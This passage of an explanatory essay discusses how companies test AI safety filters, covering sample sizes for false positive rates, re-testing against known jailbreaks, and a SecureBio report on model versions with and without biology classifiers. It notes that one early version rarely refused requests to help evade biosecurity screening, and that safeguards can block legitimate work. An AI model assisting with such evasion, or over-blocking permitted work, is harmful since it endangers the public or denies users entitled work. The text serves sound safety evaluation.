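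The examples also need to vary. Testing a filter on 2,200 prompts made by rewording 50 requests provides much less information than testing it on 2,200 unrelated prompts, because a filter that misses one version of a request will often miss the others.

The pool of harmless messages may need to be even larger. If researchers use 10,000 harmless messages to set the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate, the threshold depends on only ten false alarms. The true rate could easily be between 0.05% and 0.18%. In the bell-curve model, that uncertainty could move a 95% detection rate to anywhere from 92% to 97%, which is more than the drop the experiment is designed to detect. With 100,000 harmless messages, the range narrows to about 94% to 96%. Using the same pool for both versions should reduce the error further.

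### What companies already re-test

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards against jailbreaks found in earlier versions and reported no material regressions. However, the company was checking the effects of a new model rather than an added policy. Policies can change more often than models because editing a policy requires no retraining.

Each layer needs its own check, as an outside test of a later model shows. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of versions of the model with and without OpenAI's biology classifiers. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards refused every such request throughout, so testing only the whole system would have missed the problem.

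If an added policy weakened a filter, the main model's refusals might hide the loss until an attacker got past them. A company therefore needs to test the filter alone as well as the complete system.

SecureBio's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra also shows why the false positive rate matters. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. But Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%. In the bell-curve model, these results imply a separation of about 2.6 standard deviations for Astra and 2.7 for Sol. Astra's higher refusal rate could therefore come entirely from being stricter rather than from recognising danger better.

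### What separate filters still share

The main objection to separate filters is that they still try the same users' patience and take up the same engineers' time. A user whose work keeps getting blocked doesn't care which filter is responsible. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Giving the brand filter its own weights doesn't reduce complaints about blocked work, though having it log violations instead of blocking them would avoid adding to those complaints.

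More filters also mean more work. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. A company with ten such classifiers for each of three models would have 30 to maintain. Testing also takes a lot of computing power. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 chip.

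Access programmes need staff as well. Anthropic aims to review applications from professional attack testers within two weeks, but says high demand is causing delays. It also warns that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked.

But keeping the filters separate also saves some work, because engineers can change a brand rule without re-testing the weapons filter. If a company changes its business rules often, this could save more engineering time than the extra filters require.
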